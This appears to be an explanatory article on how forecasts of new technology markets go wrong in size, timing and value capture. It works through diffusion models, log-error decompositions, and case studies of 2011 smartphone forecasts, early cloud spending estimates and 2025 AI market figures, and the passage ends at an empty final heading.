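# Errors of size, timing and value capture in past forecasts of new technology markets

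## How forecasts of new technology markets are made

A market forecast is an estimate of how much of a product people will buy, or how much they will spend on it, by some future date. Manufacturers use forecasts to decide how much factory capacity to build, and investors use them to decide what a company is worth. Established products are easier to forecast because their past sales are a fair guide to future ones. A new technology has no past sales, and its makers often do not yet know who the customers will be.

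Forecasters made early predictions for the markets in personal computers, mobile phones, the internet and cloud computing (computing power and storage that customers rent over a network). Many of these predictions were badly wrong, in different ways.

Technology forecasting, broadly defined, also covers inventions and their performance. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) includes predictions of when a machine will exist and how well it will work. A market forecast starts with a product that exists or nearly does, and concerns buyers and money.

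### What a forecast contains

A typical forecast attaches a quantity, such as dollars of spending, to a date. Gartner (2026), a large research firm that sells data on technology spending, projects that customers worldwide will spend $42 billion in 2026 and $66 billion in 2027 on rented computing infrastructure built for AI work. Gartner also compares this with spending on all rented infrastructure, and the AI share rises from about 10 percent in 2025 to about 15 percent in 2026.

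Every market size figure has a market boundary, the list of products, buyers and countries it includes. For 2025, Gartner counts $222 billion of spending on rented infrastructure, Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* (2026) gives $419 billion for cloud infrastructure services, and SiliconANGLE's *Grading our 2025 enterprise technology predictions* (2025) gives about $980 billion by including software that customers rent online.

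People also confuse adopters with sales. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, distinguish adopters, the customers who have bought at least once, from sales, which include second purchases and replacements. Mauboussin and Callahan (2015), in *Total Addressable Market*, a report for the bank Credit Suisse, point out that sales can fall while the number of users rises. If 100 million owners replace their phones every two years, they buy 50 million phones a year, but 150 million owners who keep their phones for four years buy fewer than 38 million.

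Forecasts can also go wrong by confusing spending, which is what buyers pay, with revenue, which is what a particular firm takes in. If a shopper pays a store $1,000 for a computer, the store books $1,000, the manufacturer might book $900 and the chip supplier $150. Adding up the three firms' revenue gives $2,050 from $1,000 of spending.

### Four ways of reaching a number

Companies often forecast without any formal method. Goodwin and colleagues cite two surveys in which managers' own judgment was the most common way to forecast a new product. They distrust it because people extrapolate even straight lines poorly and do worse with exponential growth, and because a manager who wants money for a project has a motive to exaggerate its prospects. The more explicit methods fall into four types, which forecasters often combine.

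The simplest is to take a share of money that people already spend. In 2014 Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued the ride-hailing company Uber this way. As Mauboussin and Callahan tell it, Damodaran estimated the taxi and car-service business at $100 billion and gave Uber a tenth of it:

$100 billion × 10% = $10 billion a year

Bill Gurley, an early investor in Uber, replied that the company would replace many other ways of moving people and goods. He put the spending on those services at $450 billion to $1.3 trillion and Uber's share at up to 25 percent. The top of that range comes to $325 billion, more than thirty times the estimate he was answering, although both came from multiplying a market's size by Uber's share. Gurley could point to San Francisco, where Uber's revenue was already several times the $140 million that the whole taxi and car-service trade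 took. The result of this method depends almost entirely on which existing spending the forecaster picks, and the method fails when a new product brings in people who never bought the old one. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Market size estimation* similarly warns against treating the stock of a product already in use as the potential demand.

A forecaster can instead pick an earlier product and assume that the new one will follow it. Mauboussin and Callahan list how long various technologies took to reach half of American homes: 19 years for the personal computer, 14 for the cell phone. Someone who expected home internet access to behave like the cell phone would have written

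launch year + 14 = year when half of homes have internet access

and the date would have come out four years too late, because internet access took only 10 years. With the personal computer as the model, the error would have been nine years. There is a further bias in this method, which Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, describe. The products with long sales records are the ones that succeeded, so comparison with them makes almost any new product look promising.

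Or the forecaster can ask people what they plan to buy. Respondents overstate, so analysts usually discount the answers, using what happened after earlier surveys. Goodwin and colleagues give example weights of 0.96 for people in the most likely group and 0.36 for the next. Say that out of 1,000 people 100 fall in the top group and 200 in the next, and that everyone else counts as zero. Then the estimate is

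(100 × 0.96 + 200 × 0.36) ÷ 1,000 = 16.8% of the market

which the forecaster multiplies by the number of potential customers. Morwitz, in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, reviews sixty years of research and concludes that stated plans do predict sales, though imperfectly. Buyers change their minds. Corporate technology managers went into 2025 expecting their budgets to grow by 5.3 percent, according to SiliconANGLE, and during the year that expectation dropped to about 3.4 percent. The trouble is worse with really new products, since many people buy only after they have heard from somebody who owns one, and they cannot report in advance what they will hear.

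The remaining method fits an S-shaped diffusion curve to adoption over time. Adoption of a successful product tends to rise slowly at first, then steeply, then flatten. Three numbers describe the curve. The ceiling is the level at which adoption flattens, the speed is how steeply it climbs, and the midpoint is the date it reaches half the ceiling. Takeoff, when sales growth turns from slow to rapid, comes well before the midpoint.

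Forecasters most often use a version that the marketing professor Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many variants that have grown out of it. Bass assumed two motives for buying: some people respond to advertising or news, and others copy people who already own the product. Mauboussin and Callahan report average strengths for the two motives of 0.037 and 0.327 across past products. Take a ceiling of 500 customers, of whom 100 have already bought. New buyers in the next year number

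(0.037 + 0.327 × 100/500) × 400 ≈ 41

Repeating the calculation gives 46 the year after, about 50 in each of the next two years, and then a decline, because fewer people are left to buy. Anyone who extrapolates from the steep stretch will forecast too many sales. Makers of color televisions did this in the 1960s. By 1968 they had capacity for 14 million sets a year, but sales peaked at 6 million.

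The inputs are hard to estimate before there are any sales. Lilien and colleagues say that fitting the curve takes at least four observations, by which time a firm has already made its critical investments. Even then, they advise taking the ceiling from another source, such as a survey of long-term buying plans. Bass did this for satellite television in 1992, before its launch. Bass, Gordon and colleagues (2001) explain in *DIRECTV* that the inputs came partly from a survey of potential customers and partly from what they call guessing by analogy. They set the ceiling at 16 percent of homes with a television and took the speed of adoption from cable television in the 1980s. They forecast 9.4 million subscribing homes in 1999, and the actual figure was just under 10 million. The forecast was accurate, but it is a single case that the forecasters reported themselves, and satellite television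 had an unusually close predecessor in cable.

### Who makes forecasts and who uses them

Research firms such as Gartner, IDC and Forrester sell forecasts. Gartner builds a separate model for each market segment, and its standard product covers the past two years and the next five. It reports relationships with 12,000 enterprises, and its clients use the figures to check their own. Investment banks make forecasts to value companies. Vendors and network operators make them to plan production and capacity, and some publish them. In the mid-1990s the trade press carried projections of mobile subscribers from the equipment makers Motorola and Ericsson, the operator AT&T, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

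Tim Kelly, who ran the ITU's operations analysis, wrote in *Forecasting the mobile communications market* (1996) that investors are major buyers of forecasts. He added that tables comparing old forecasts with actual results are rare because nobody likes to admit to being wrong.

The National Research Council argues that a forecast does not strictly need to be accurate, because it succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. That is reasonable, but nobody can observe what people would have decided without the forecast. Researchers can at least compare an old forecast with the actual figure.

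### The four markets

Hobbyists and small businesses were buying personal computers before IBM sold one. The Apple II went on sale in 1977, and by 1980 sales of very small computers were in the hundreds of thousands. IBM, then the dominant computer company with 40 percent of the world market, launched its PC on August 12, 1981, and sold about a million in three years, according to *The IBM PC, Part 1*, a history of the machine. Manufacturers now ship hundreds of millions of PCs each year.

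Value capture describes which layers and firms end up with a market's revenue and profit. A layer is one stage of an industry, such as chips, operating systems, devices, networks or applications. In personal computers, much of the revenue and profit went to Microsoft and Intel, whichever company made the computer, and IBM did not end up as the largest earner. This happened because IBM, in a hurry to launch, bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, which had paid $50,000 for the rights to that system. IBM did not secure an exclusive license, so Microsoft could sell the same software to IBM's competitors. By March 1983, more than 20 clones of the IBM PC were on the market.

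Taxi firms, hauliers and armed forces used mobile radio long before the public did. Cellular service for ordinary customers began in Scandinavia and Japan in the early 1980s and reached North America and Western Europe by the middle of the decade. Kelly dates a second surge in growth to early 1993, driven in different countries by new digital networks, more competitors or lower prices. At the end of 1994 the world had about 55 million cellular users, roughly one for every hundred people. There are now more mobile subscriptions than people. Network operators earned a lot in Kelly's day. Apple, which sold no phone until 2007, later earned more from handsets than any other company.

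The internet has no single launch date. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, and commercial carriers took over the main American network from the government in 1995. Home use grew quickly compared with earlier technologies, as the ten-year figure above suggests, and most of the world's people are now online. Much of the money comes from advertising. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, including over $60 billion from YouTube's advertising and subscriptions, according to Neowin's *Alphabet hits $400B annual revenue milestone as Google Cloud surges 48%*. Some of Alphabet's revenue also belongs to the cloud market.

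Cloud computing in its present form dates from 2006, when Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its storage service in March and began renting out virtual computers in August. Its takeoff is hard to date from outside, because Amazon did not report the business separately until 2015. Spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 percent in a year, according to Synergy data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26 percent of it, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. AWS made an operating profit of $45.6 billion on revenue of $128.7 billion in 2025. Microsoft and Google had made their fortunes in earlier markets on this list, while Amazon had started out selling books.

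A forecast for any of these markets could be wrong about size, timing or shares. A size error is the gap between the forecast size of the market and its actual size. A timing error is the number of years early or late that the market reached the forecast level. A share error is the gap between the share forecast for a layer or firm and the share it got. These errors can occur together, and one can hide another, which makes it harder to tell which of them forecasters get most wrong.

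## Splitting one forecast error into size, timing and share

To forecast a firm's revenue in a new market, an analyst usually multiplies three guesses:

firm revenue = market size × layer share × firm share

Layer share is the part of the market's money that goes to one layer, such as operating systems. Firm share is the part of that layer's money that goes to one firm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst expects a market of $100 billion, with 20 percent going to operating systems and half of that to one firm. The forecast for the firm is $10 billion. The market then reaches $200 billion and operating systems get 30 percent, but the firm gets a tenth of that, or $6 billion.

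The market was twice as big as the analyst expected, but the firm's share of its layer was only a fifth of the analyst's guess. These errors partly cancelled, so the forecast looks fairly good for a new technology if you compare only $10 billion with $6 billion.

### Making the errors add up

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they give a simple way to separate the three mistakes. The log error of any quantity is

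log error = ln(actual ÷ forecast)

It is zero for a perfect forecast, positive when the actual figure is higher and negative when it is lower. Doubling gives +0.69 and halving gives −0.69, so misses in the two directions count equally. For small errors the number is close to a percentage: a log error of 0.05 is a miss of about 5 percent. For the invented firm:

ln(200/100) + ln(30/20) + ln(10/50) = ln(6/10)

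0.69 + 0.41 − 1.61 = −0.51

The split works only if the forecast and the actual figure use the same market boundary. The layers' shares add up to 100 percent only if each share is based on the money that layer keeps after paying its suppliers. For the $1,000 computer from the previous section, the store keeps $100, the manufacturer $750 and the chip supplier $150.

Companies have long split budget misses in a similar way. Mitchell and Olsen's *Marketing Control* traces the split between market size and market share to a 1977 article by James Hulbert and Norman Toy, who applied it to misses in units sold. Hulbert and Toy wanted to avoid blaming managers for the size of the market, which managers cannot control.

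Mitchell and Olsen use a made-up hotel. Its budget assumed 3,600 room nights, 1 percent of a local market of 360,000. The market turned out to be 495,000, and the hotel sold 3,000, about 0.6 percent. At the budgeted price of $99, the missing 600 nights come to $59,400. Hulbert and Toy's method changes the market first, while holding the share at its budgeted 1 percent, and changes the share second:

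market size: $99 × 1% × 135,000 extra nights = +$133,650

market share: $99 × 495,000 × (0.606% − 1%) = −$193,050

Changing the share first gives −$140,400 for the share and +$81,000 for the market. The total is still −$59,400, but the gain from the larger market is $52,650 smaller. Mitchell and Olsen print both versions, nearly to the dollar, one in their text and the other in their table, without commenting on the difference. In an endnote, they call a similar choice, in the split between price and quantity, "somewhat arbitrary."

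The $52,650, which accountants call the joint variance, arises only because both factors changed, so it belongs to neither alone. Sorochuk, Wilck and Leemis (2023), in *Budget Variance Analysis for Various Numbers and Combinations of Responsibility Centers*, describe about a hundred years of argument over where to put it. Three factors can be changed one at a time in six possible orders. They suggest averaging over the orders when no single manager is responsible, which for the hotel gives +$107,325 and −$166,725. They also point out that a manager who wants to look good on pricing will pick the order that gives pricing the best result.

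Using log errors avoids the argument about order. The hotel's are +0.32 for the market and −0.50 for the share, which add up to −0.18 in either order. The method also works with more factors. The hotel planned to charge 110 percent of an industry price of $90, and ended up charging 125 percent of an industry price of $80. Its price was therefore $100 instead of the planned $99, a log error of +0.01, made up of −0.12 for the industry price and +0.13 for the hotel's price relative to it.

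The method has two drawbacks. A log error is not an amount of money, so a company cannot enter it directly in its accounts. The method also fails when a value is zero. If an analyst left a firm out of a forecast, the firm's forecast share was zero, so the ratio of actual to forecast share, and therefore its logarithm, is undefined.

### Adding time

The formula so far describes one year. Timing requires a path, and the simplest one is a diffusion curve known as the logistic:

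N(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

N(t) is the market's size in year t, M is the ceiling, k is the speed and t0 is the midpoint date.

If the market follows the expected curve but d years late, every point on the curve moves d years to the right, which is the same as replacing t0 with t0 + d. This shift is a pure timing error. A pure size error changes M and stretches the curve vertically.

A sideways shift also changes the size of the market on any fixed date. Let g be the log growth rate, the amount that ln N rises in a year. If the market is d years late, its size today is the size that the analyst expected d years ago. While g is roughly constant, that earlier size is smaller by a factor of e^(−g × d), and so

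log error at a fixed date ≈ −g × d

A market that is early by d years gives the same number with a plus sign.

In March 2011 IDC expected smartphone shipments to grow by 49.2 percent that year, a log growth rate of ln(1.492) = 0.40. At that rate, a forecast that is wrong only about timing, by one year, will miss the market's size by a factor of 1.49. A six-month error gives a factor of 1.22, and a two-year error gives 2.23.

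On a logistic curve the growth rate falls as the market fills up. Taking the logarithm of N(t) and differentiating gives

g = k × (1 − N/M)

With a speed of 0.55, g is close to 0.55 when the market is tiny, 0.275 at the midpoint and 0.055 at nine-tenths of the ceiling. A one-year delay makes the market about 42 percent smaller than forecast in the first case, 24 percent in the second and 5 percent in the third. A modest timing error can therefore look like a very large size error in a young market but is almost invisible in an old one.

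### Why one date is not enough

Many published forecasts give a single figure for a single year. When the figure is wrong, readers can't tell from it alone whether the market was smaller or later than expected.

Take another invented case. An analyst expects a ceiling of 1,000 million units a year, a speed of 0.55 and a midpoint in year 5, so the forecast for year 5 is 500 million. Actual sales that year are 250 million. Perhaps the ceiling is really 500 million and the analyst had the date right. Or perhaps the ceiling is right and the market is two years late, since

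1,000 / (1 + e^(0.55 × 2)) ≈ 250

A ceiling of about 680 million and a delay of one year would also give 250 million. By year 10 the first two explanations lead to very different sales, 470 million units for the small market and 839 million for the late one. A manufacturer deciding in year 5 whether to keep its factories would need to know which explanation was right.

The growth rate in year 5 is a clue. The late market would be growing at a log rate of 0.41, because it is still young, and the small market at 0.275. But the clue relies on knowing the speed, and early sales cannot supply the rest. Far below the ceiling the logistic curve is nearly a plain exponential, and for an exponential

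A × e^(g(t − d)) = (A × e^(−g × d)) × e^(g × t)

The left side describes a market that is d years late, and the right side describes one that is on time but smaller by a fixed factor. The two curves are identical, so a forecaster can't tell them apart from early data, however much there is.

Two kinds of extra information help separate errors of size from errors of timing. One is the market's later path, especially the period when growth slows and the ceiling becomes visible. Analysts can estimate the ceiling earlier, but with great uncertainty. The other is a forecast that covers several dates, because it shows the path the analyst expected and not just one point on it. With both, analysts can shift one path in time and see how much of the gap between the two paths closes.

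Meteorologists do exactly this with rain. A forecast may have the right storm in the wrong place, and a simple comparison of the two maps punishes it twice, once for rain that did not fall where the forecast put it and again for missing the rain that fell elsewhere. Ebert and McBride (2000), in *Verification of precipitation in weather systems*, slide the forecast patch of rain across the map until the total squared difference from the observed rain is as small as possible. The distance it moved is the location error. CAWCR's *CRA verification*, a guide from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, gives the arithmetic, in which MSE is the mean squared error:

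displacement = MSE before the slide − MSE after the slide

volume = (mean forecast rain − mean observed rain)², after the slide

pattern = MSE after the slide − volume

Displacement error corresponds to timing, and volume error to size. Pattern error is the remainder, which for a market would be a curve of the wrong shape, such as one that rises too slowly. Du (2000) describes an even closer analogy, the split by Hoffman and colleagues (1995), in which the size part is a constant multiplier applied to the shifted forecast.

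Ebert and McBride applied their method to four years of Australian rain forecasts made 24 hours ahead. Location was generally the largest source of error, although for falls of more than 100 millimeters a day the most frequent problem was too little forecast rain. The method shifts the forecast into place before measuring volume, so it counts any error that shifting can remove as displacement. That order is a choice, like the accountants' choice, and it would matter more for markets. A patch of rain has edges on every side that fix its location, whereas a growing market has only a rising slope, and shifting can remove nearly all the error from a slope.

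The CAWCR guide also warns that the forecast must resemble the observed rain closely enough for the two to be matched, which biases the results towards decent forecasts. Market forecasts have the same problem, because the timing error is undefined if a product never sells at the forecast level.

### Smartphones in 2015, as forecast in 2011

In early 2011 the phone maker Nokia announced that it would replace its own operating system, Symbian, with Microsoft's Windows Phone. Symbian ran on 37.6 percent of the smartphones sold in 2010. That spring IDC and Gartner forecast the size of the smartphone market in 2015 and each operating system's share of it. Both firms kept counting smartphones afterwards, so the errors in size, timing and share can all be calculated.

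In April 2011, Gartner forecast sales of 1,104.9 million smartphones in 2015, according to a table reprinted in domain-b's *Android gain 49 % global smartphone OS market by end 2012* (2011). IDC's March forecast gave no total for 2015, but its growth rates imply about 926 million. In June, IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market Expected to Grow 55% in 2011* put the figure at 982 million.

The actual numbers were much higher. Gartner (2016) counted 1,423.9 million smartphones sold to end users in 2015, and IDC counted 1.44 billion shipped by manufacturers. The two firms' totals differ by more than 5 percent in some years, so each forecast should be compared with the same firm's count.

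| Forecast | Forecast for 2015 (millions) | Actual (millions) | Ratio | Log error | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, March 2011 | 926 (implied) | 1,440 | 1.55 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Gartner, April 2011 | 1,105 | 1,424 | 1.29 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| IDC, June 2011 | 982 | 1,440 | 1.47 | 0.38 | 2.1 |

The last column is the gap between 2015 and the date the market reached the forecast level. Gartner (2015) reports sales of 969.7 million in 2013 and 1,244.9 million in 2014. A straight line between those figures crosses Gartner's forecast of 1,104.9 million about one and a half years before 2015. IDC's totals were 725.3 million in 2012 and 1,004 million in 2013, according to IBTimes UK's *Large Screens and Low Prices Push Smartphone Shipments Above One Billion*, so the market passed IDC's June figure about two years early.

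The log error and the years early measure the same miss in different units, so adding them would count it twice. Gartner's table also has a forecast for 2012, 630.5 million, which helps separate size from timing. Gartner (2014) counted 680.1 million that year, only 8 percent more. Sales in 2012 would have been about 835 million if the whole market had run a year and a half ahead of Gartner's path, or about 813 million if it had been 1.29 times as large throughout, so neither explanation fits on its own.

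The gap opened later. Gartner's forecast implies average growth of about 21 percent a year between 2012 and 2015. Actual sales grew by 42 percent in 2013, 28 percent in 2014, 14 percent in 2015 and 5 percent in 2016, when they reached nearly 1.5 billion phones (Gartner, 2017). By August 2015, Gartner's research director, Anshul Gupta, already called China, the biggest market, saturated. A good part of the error was what the meteorologists call pattern, because smartphone sales rose faster than Gartner expected and then leveled off abruptly.

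It is harder to tell whether the ceiling was also wrong, because Gartner's table stops at 2015. The forecast was still rising steeply then, and would have reached about 1.5 billion in 2018 if growth had halved to 10 percent a year. On that assumption, Gartner had roughly the right ceiling but the wrong date. This is weak evidence, though, because a different assumption about what Gartner expected after 2015 would give a different answer.

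The forecasts of operating systems' market shares were much further off. Gartner gave Microsoft 19.5 percent of the 2015 market, IDC gave it 20.9 percent in March and 20.3 percent in June, and both firms ranked it second, behind Google's Android. Gartner's four quarterly counts for 2015, beginning with Gartner (2015) for the first quarter, give Microsoft 1.9 percent. The table compares Gartner's forecast with those counts. "All others" includes Symbian, and the differences are calculated from unrounded shares.

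| Operating system | Forecast share (%) | Actual share (%) | Difference (points) | Log error of share | Log error of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 48.8 | 81.6 | +32.8 | +0.51 | +0.77 |
| iOS (Apple) | 17.2 | 15.9 | −1.3 | −0.08 | +0.17 |
| Windows | 19.5 | 1.9 | −17.7 | −2.34 | −2.09 |
| BlackBerry | 11.1 | 0.3 | −10.8 | −3.59 | −3.34 |
| All others | 3.3 | 0.3 | −3.0 | −2.35 | −2.10 |

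Each figure in the last column is the log error of the share plus the log error of the market, which is 0.25. Gartner expected sales of 216.0 million Windows phones, and customers bought 26.7 million, about an eighth as many. The error in share alone would have reduced sales to a tenth of the forecast, but the market was larger than Gartner forecast, which raised them to an eighth. Gartner's forecast of Apple's share was nearly right, and almost all of the error in iPhone sales came from the size of the market.

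Nokia's announcement explains much of what both firms got right and wrong. They correctly expected Symbian to nearly disappear, but wrongly expected Windows Phone to inherit a good part of Nokia's customers. IDC made its forecast conditional on a smooth transition at Nokia, and Gartner said it had raised its Windows forecast solely because of the alliance. The share forecasts were already wrong by 2012, when Gartner had predicted 10.8 percent for Windows and the actual figure was 2.5 percent. Gartner had also predicted that Windows would be the third-largest system by 2013. Windows did reach third place, with 3.2 percent, because BlackBerry had collapsed. By November 2015, Gartner expected Windows to remain a small part of the market.

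The text of IDC's March 2016 release puts 2015 Windows phone shipments at 11.1 million, but the growth rate in the release's table implies about 29 million. The higher figure is close to Gartner's, and using it makes IDC's share error for Windows also about 18 points.

All of these are shares of phones shipped, not of money spent. IDC put the average selling price of a smartphone in 2015 at $295 and of an iPhone at $713. Apple shipped about 16 percent of the phones, so at these prices it accounted for about 39 percent of the spending. A forecast could therefore get every share in the table right and still be badly wrong about value capture.

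### Two measures, two rankings

The log error in the table is −2.34 for Windows and 0.25 for the whole market, but this roughly tenfold difference is partly a product of the measure. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so Gartner's forecast of 48.8 percent for Android could never have produced a log error above +0.72, however completely Android won. There is no limit in the other direction, and a platform that shrinks to almost nothing produces an enormous log error even if few phones are involved. Market size has no upper bound, so a forecast of it can miss by any factor in either direction.

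The alternative is to count the percentage points of the market that a forecast gave to the wrong owners:

points misallocated = ½ × the sum of |actual share − forecast share|

The factor of one half is there because every point of share one platform loses is gained by another. Gartner's forecast misallocated 33 points of the market, and IDC's June forecast misallocated about 37.

The worst forecast depends on whether error is measured in logs or in percentage points. BlackBerry has by far the largest log error, and Android ranks fourth out of five. In percentage points, Android has the largest error and BlackBerry the third largest. Log error suits a supplier that had built its plans around BlackBerry, whose share was 97 percent below the forecast. An investor trying to see where most of the market went would care more about the Android error in percentage points.

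The choice of measure also affects how large the share error is relative to the size error. In Gartner's forecast, the unweighted average of the five platforms' log errors of share, ignoring signs, is 1.77, seven times the log error for the market. Weighting each platform by the phones it sold reduces the average to 0.49, about twice the market's log error. Counted in phones, the share error of 33 points of the actual market is 466 million, about one and a half times the size error of 317 million. This ratio depends on the order in which the two errors are calculated, because 33 points of the market that Gartner forecast is only 362 million phones.

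Share was the larger error on all of these measures, but the margin ranged from small to a factor of seven. Unlike errors in points, log errors can be added across factors and compared with the g × d rule for timing, but only points can be used for a firm that the forecaster never mentioned.

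## What the forecasts counted and which of them survive

The smartphone forecasts were fairly easy to check because the research firms roughly agreed on what a smartphone was and kept counting them. In 2008 people did not agree on what cloud computing was. Gupta (2009), in *Wall street journal article and market size?*, a post to an online discussion group, listed three estimates from that day's newspaper. IDC expected $42 billion by 2011, Gartner expected $56.3 billion in 2009, and the investment bank Merrill Lynch had predicted $160 billion by 2011. One reader replied, "Are we talking about the same thing?" The estimates did measure different things, and the list also gave the wrong year for IDC's forecast, which was for 2012.

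### Cloud computing in 2008 and 2009

According to Information Age's *Cloud computing spending leaps 21%*, $33 billion of Gartner's $56.3 billion figure was online advertising, such as the ads that Google sells. Another $13.6 billion was for e-commerce, human resources and payment services. Rented computing infrastructure came to $3.2 billion, and the remaining $6.5 billion was mostly software that customers rent online. Ben Pring, a Gartner vice president, said in Channel Insider's *Cloud Computing Heading for the Stratosphere* (2009) that Gartner regarded advertising as a form of business process.

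IDC's *IT Cloud Services Forecast* (2008) covers business spending on five kinds of product bought as online services: business applications, development software, systems software, storage and servers. It excludes advertising. It also excludes purchases by companies that simply resell a service, because IDC already counted what their customers spent. IDC expected spending to grow from $16.2 billion in 2008 to $42 billion in 2012.

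Merrill Lynch's $160 billion was an "addressable market opportunity", made up of $95 billion in business and productivity software and $65 billion in online advertising, as Hamilton (2008) reported in *'Cloud computing' seen as next wave for technology investors*. An addressable market is the money that sellers could compete for, which can be far more than buyers spend. In a follow-up described in The BLN's *Merrill Lynch unveil 'Cloud Dozen'*, the bank put the addressable market at $100 billion by 2013 but current subscription revenue at only about $8 billion. It also valued the older business applications that cloud software would replace at $90 billion a year. The earlier $95 billion is so close to this that it probably covered nearly all business applications, whether or not customers would move them to the cloud by 2011.

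The press lost this distinction. Singh (2008), in *CEO guide to Cloud Computing*, reposted an article with forecasts that the annual cloud market would reach $95 billion within five years and that 12 percent of the world's software market would move to the cloud. If $95 billion were 12 percent of the software market, that market would be worth about $790 billion. IDC estimated that businesses spent $383 billion in 2008 on its five segments, which include servers and storage as well as software.

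Much of the disagreement disappears when the forecasts count the same things. IDC later put 2009 spending at just over $16 billion, in *Through 2014 Public IT Cloud Services Will Grow* (2010), and Gartner's figure for that year was about 3.5 times as large. Gartner's figure falls to $23.3 billion without advertising, and to $9.7 billion if the other business services are also removed. IDC counted some of those services, such as human resources software, so the comparable Gartner number is between those two figures, as is IDC's. The three firms were also fairly close on online software. IDC's percentages imply $9.2 billion in 2008, Merrill Lynch had about $8 billion, and Gartner had at most $6.5 billion in 2009.

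IDC's forecast implies about $22 billion of spending on online business applications in 2012, while Merrill Lynch forecast $95 billion for 2011. Most of that gap arises because IDC forecast actual spending and Merrill Lynch estimated addressable spending. Merrill Lynch's forecast of $65 billion for online advertising in 2011 is easier to test. Gartner later counted $43.1 billion of cloud advertising that year, according to Software Strategies Blog. That is a third less than Merrill Lynch forecast, although the two firms may have defined online advertising differently.

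IDC's forecast was close to right. In September 2012 it expected that year's spending to exceed $40 billion, according to APMdigest's *Public IT Cloud Services Spending Will Approach $100 Billion in 2016* (2012). However, this checks IDC's forecast against its own estimate, and IDC may have changed what it counted in the meantime. Its later figure for 2009 was about the same as its original figure for 2008, even though it had expected growth of 27 percent a year.

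### AI spending in 2025

Published figures for the AI market vary even more. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares four figures for 2025, the largest of which is 40 times the smallest.

| Source | Figure ($ billion) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm | 37 | US companies' spending on generative AI, estimated from a survey of 495 buyers; excludes chips, cloud services for running models, and AI features in existing software |
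| Sum of vendors' run rates | 100–135 | AI revenue that suppliers worldwide disclose, after removing overlaps |
| IDC | 307 | Businesses' spending worldwide on AI software, services and some hardware, including older kinds of AI |
| Gartner | 1,478 | Nearly all products with AI in them, including phones and PCs at full price |

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it overstates the year's revenue when a company is growing quickly. Dubach's total also uses early 2026 figures for some companies, including $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. Their run rates at the end of 2025 were about $20 billion and $9 billion, and using those would lower the total by about $15 billion.

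The Next Platform's *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner's AI Spending Forecast* confirms that Gartner's number is a forecast from September 2025, up from $987.9 billion for 2024. It includes $298 billion of smartphones and $90 billion of PCs. Gartner's John-David Lovelock conceded that buyers mostly do not choose these products for their AI.

Dubach gets from the largest figure to the smallest by subtraction, in billions of dollars:

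1,478 − 389 (phones and PCs) − 282 (services) − 268 (servers) − 232 (other software, chips and so on) = 307

307 − 184 (resellers' margins, consulting, undisclosed revenue) = 123

123 − 60 (mostly revenue that companies have not disclosed in filings or earnings calls) = 63

63 − 26 (sales outside the US, older AI, consumers) = 37

Dubach's sums are correct, but some of the steps are flawed. If Dubach removes all of Gartner's services and servers, none should be left in IDC's $307 billion, yet about a quarter of IDC's figure is services and another quarter is hardware. The $232 billion deduction seems to be whatever was needed to reach IDC's total. Dubach then removes OpenAI and Anthropic, because their revenue figures come from press reports and executives' remarks. But Menlo's $37 billion includes $12.5 billion that companies spent on access to models like theirs, so it cannot be a subset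 of the remaining $63 billion. Dubach admits that the match is partly a coincidence. The deduction for phones and PCs is the best supported, and it is larger than IDC's entire figure.

Comparing individual categories is more informative. Gartner's worldwide figure for generative AI models is $14.2 billion, close to Menlo's $12.5 billion, although Menlo's covers only US companies. For AI applications, Gartner's figure is $172 billion and Menlo's is about $19 billion. Much of that gap is probably existing software with AI features, which Menlo leaves out.

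### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding up vendors' revenue is risky because AI companies sell to one another. Nvidia sells chips to Dell, which builds them into servers and sells those to Microsoft. Microsoft then charges customers to use OpenAI's models on its servers, and OpenAI counts part of that money as its own revenue. One customer's payment can therefore support AI revenue at four companies, like the $1,000 computer that produced $2,050 of revenue. Dubach removes the overlap layer by layer, using run rates in billions of dollars:

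| Layer | Reported revenue | Counted elsewhere | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 254.4 | 254.4 | 0 |
| Server makers | 73.2 | 65.9 | 7.3 |
| CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Large clouds | 63.5 | 11.0 | 52.5 |
| Model developers | 46.6 | 7.0 | 39.6 |
| Applications | 21.2 | 0 | 21.2 |
| Total | 465.2 | 342.6 | 122.6 |

Dubach excludes chips because the prices in later layers already include them. Server makers keep a thin margin, since Nvidia's chips make up 85 to 90 percent of the cost of an AI server. Microsoft accounts for 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue and resells the capacity it buys. About $11 billion of Microsoft's AI revenue is also counted in OpenAI's, and about $7 billion is counted in both Anthropic's revenue and that of the clouds that sell its models.

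Some overlap probably remains in the $123 billion, because companies that sell AI applications pay for the models behind them and Dubach does not subtract those payments.

Gartner's total may also count chips twice, because it adds $209 billion of AI chips to $268 billion of AI servers. When The Next Platform asked about this, Lovelock replied that the total was "a spending forecast, not a value-add projection" and covered what both chip companies and server companies would make. The Next Platform took this to mean that the two categories do not overlap. It seems more natural to read his reply as meaning that they do, since a value-added total would subtract the chips from the price of a server.

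### Which forecasts people remember

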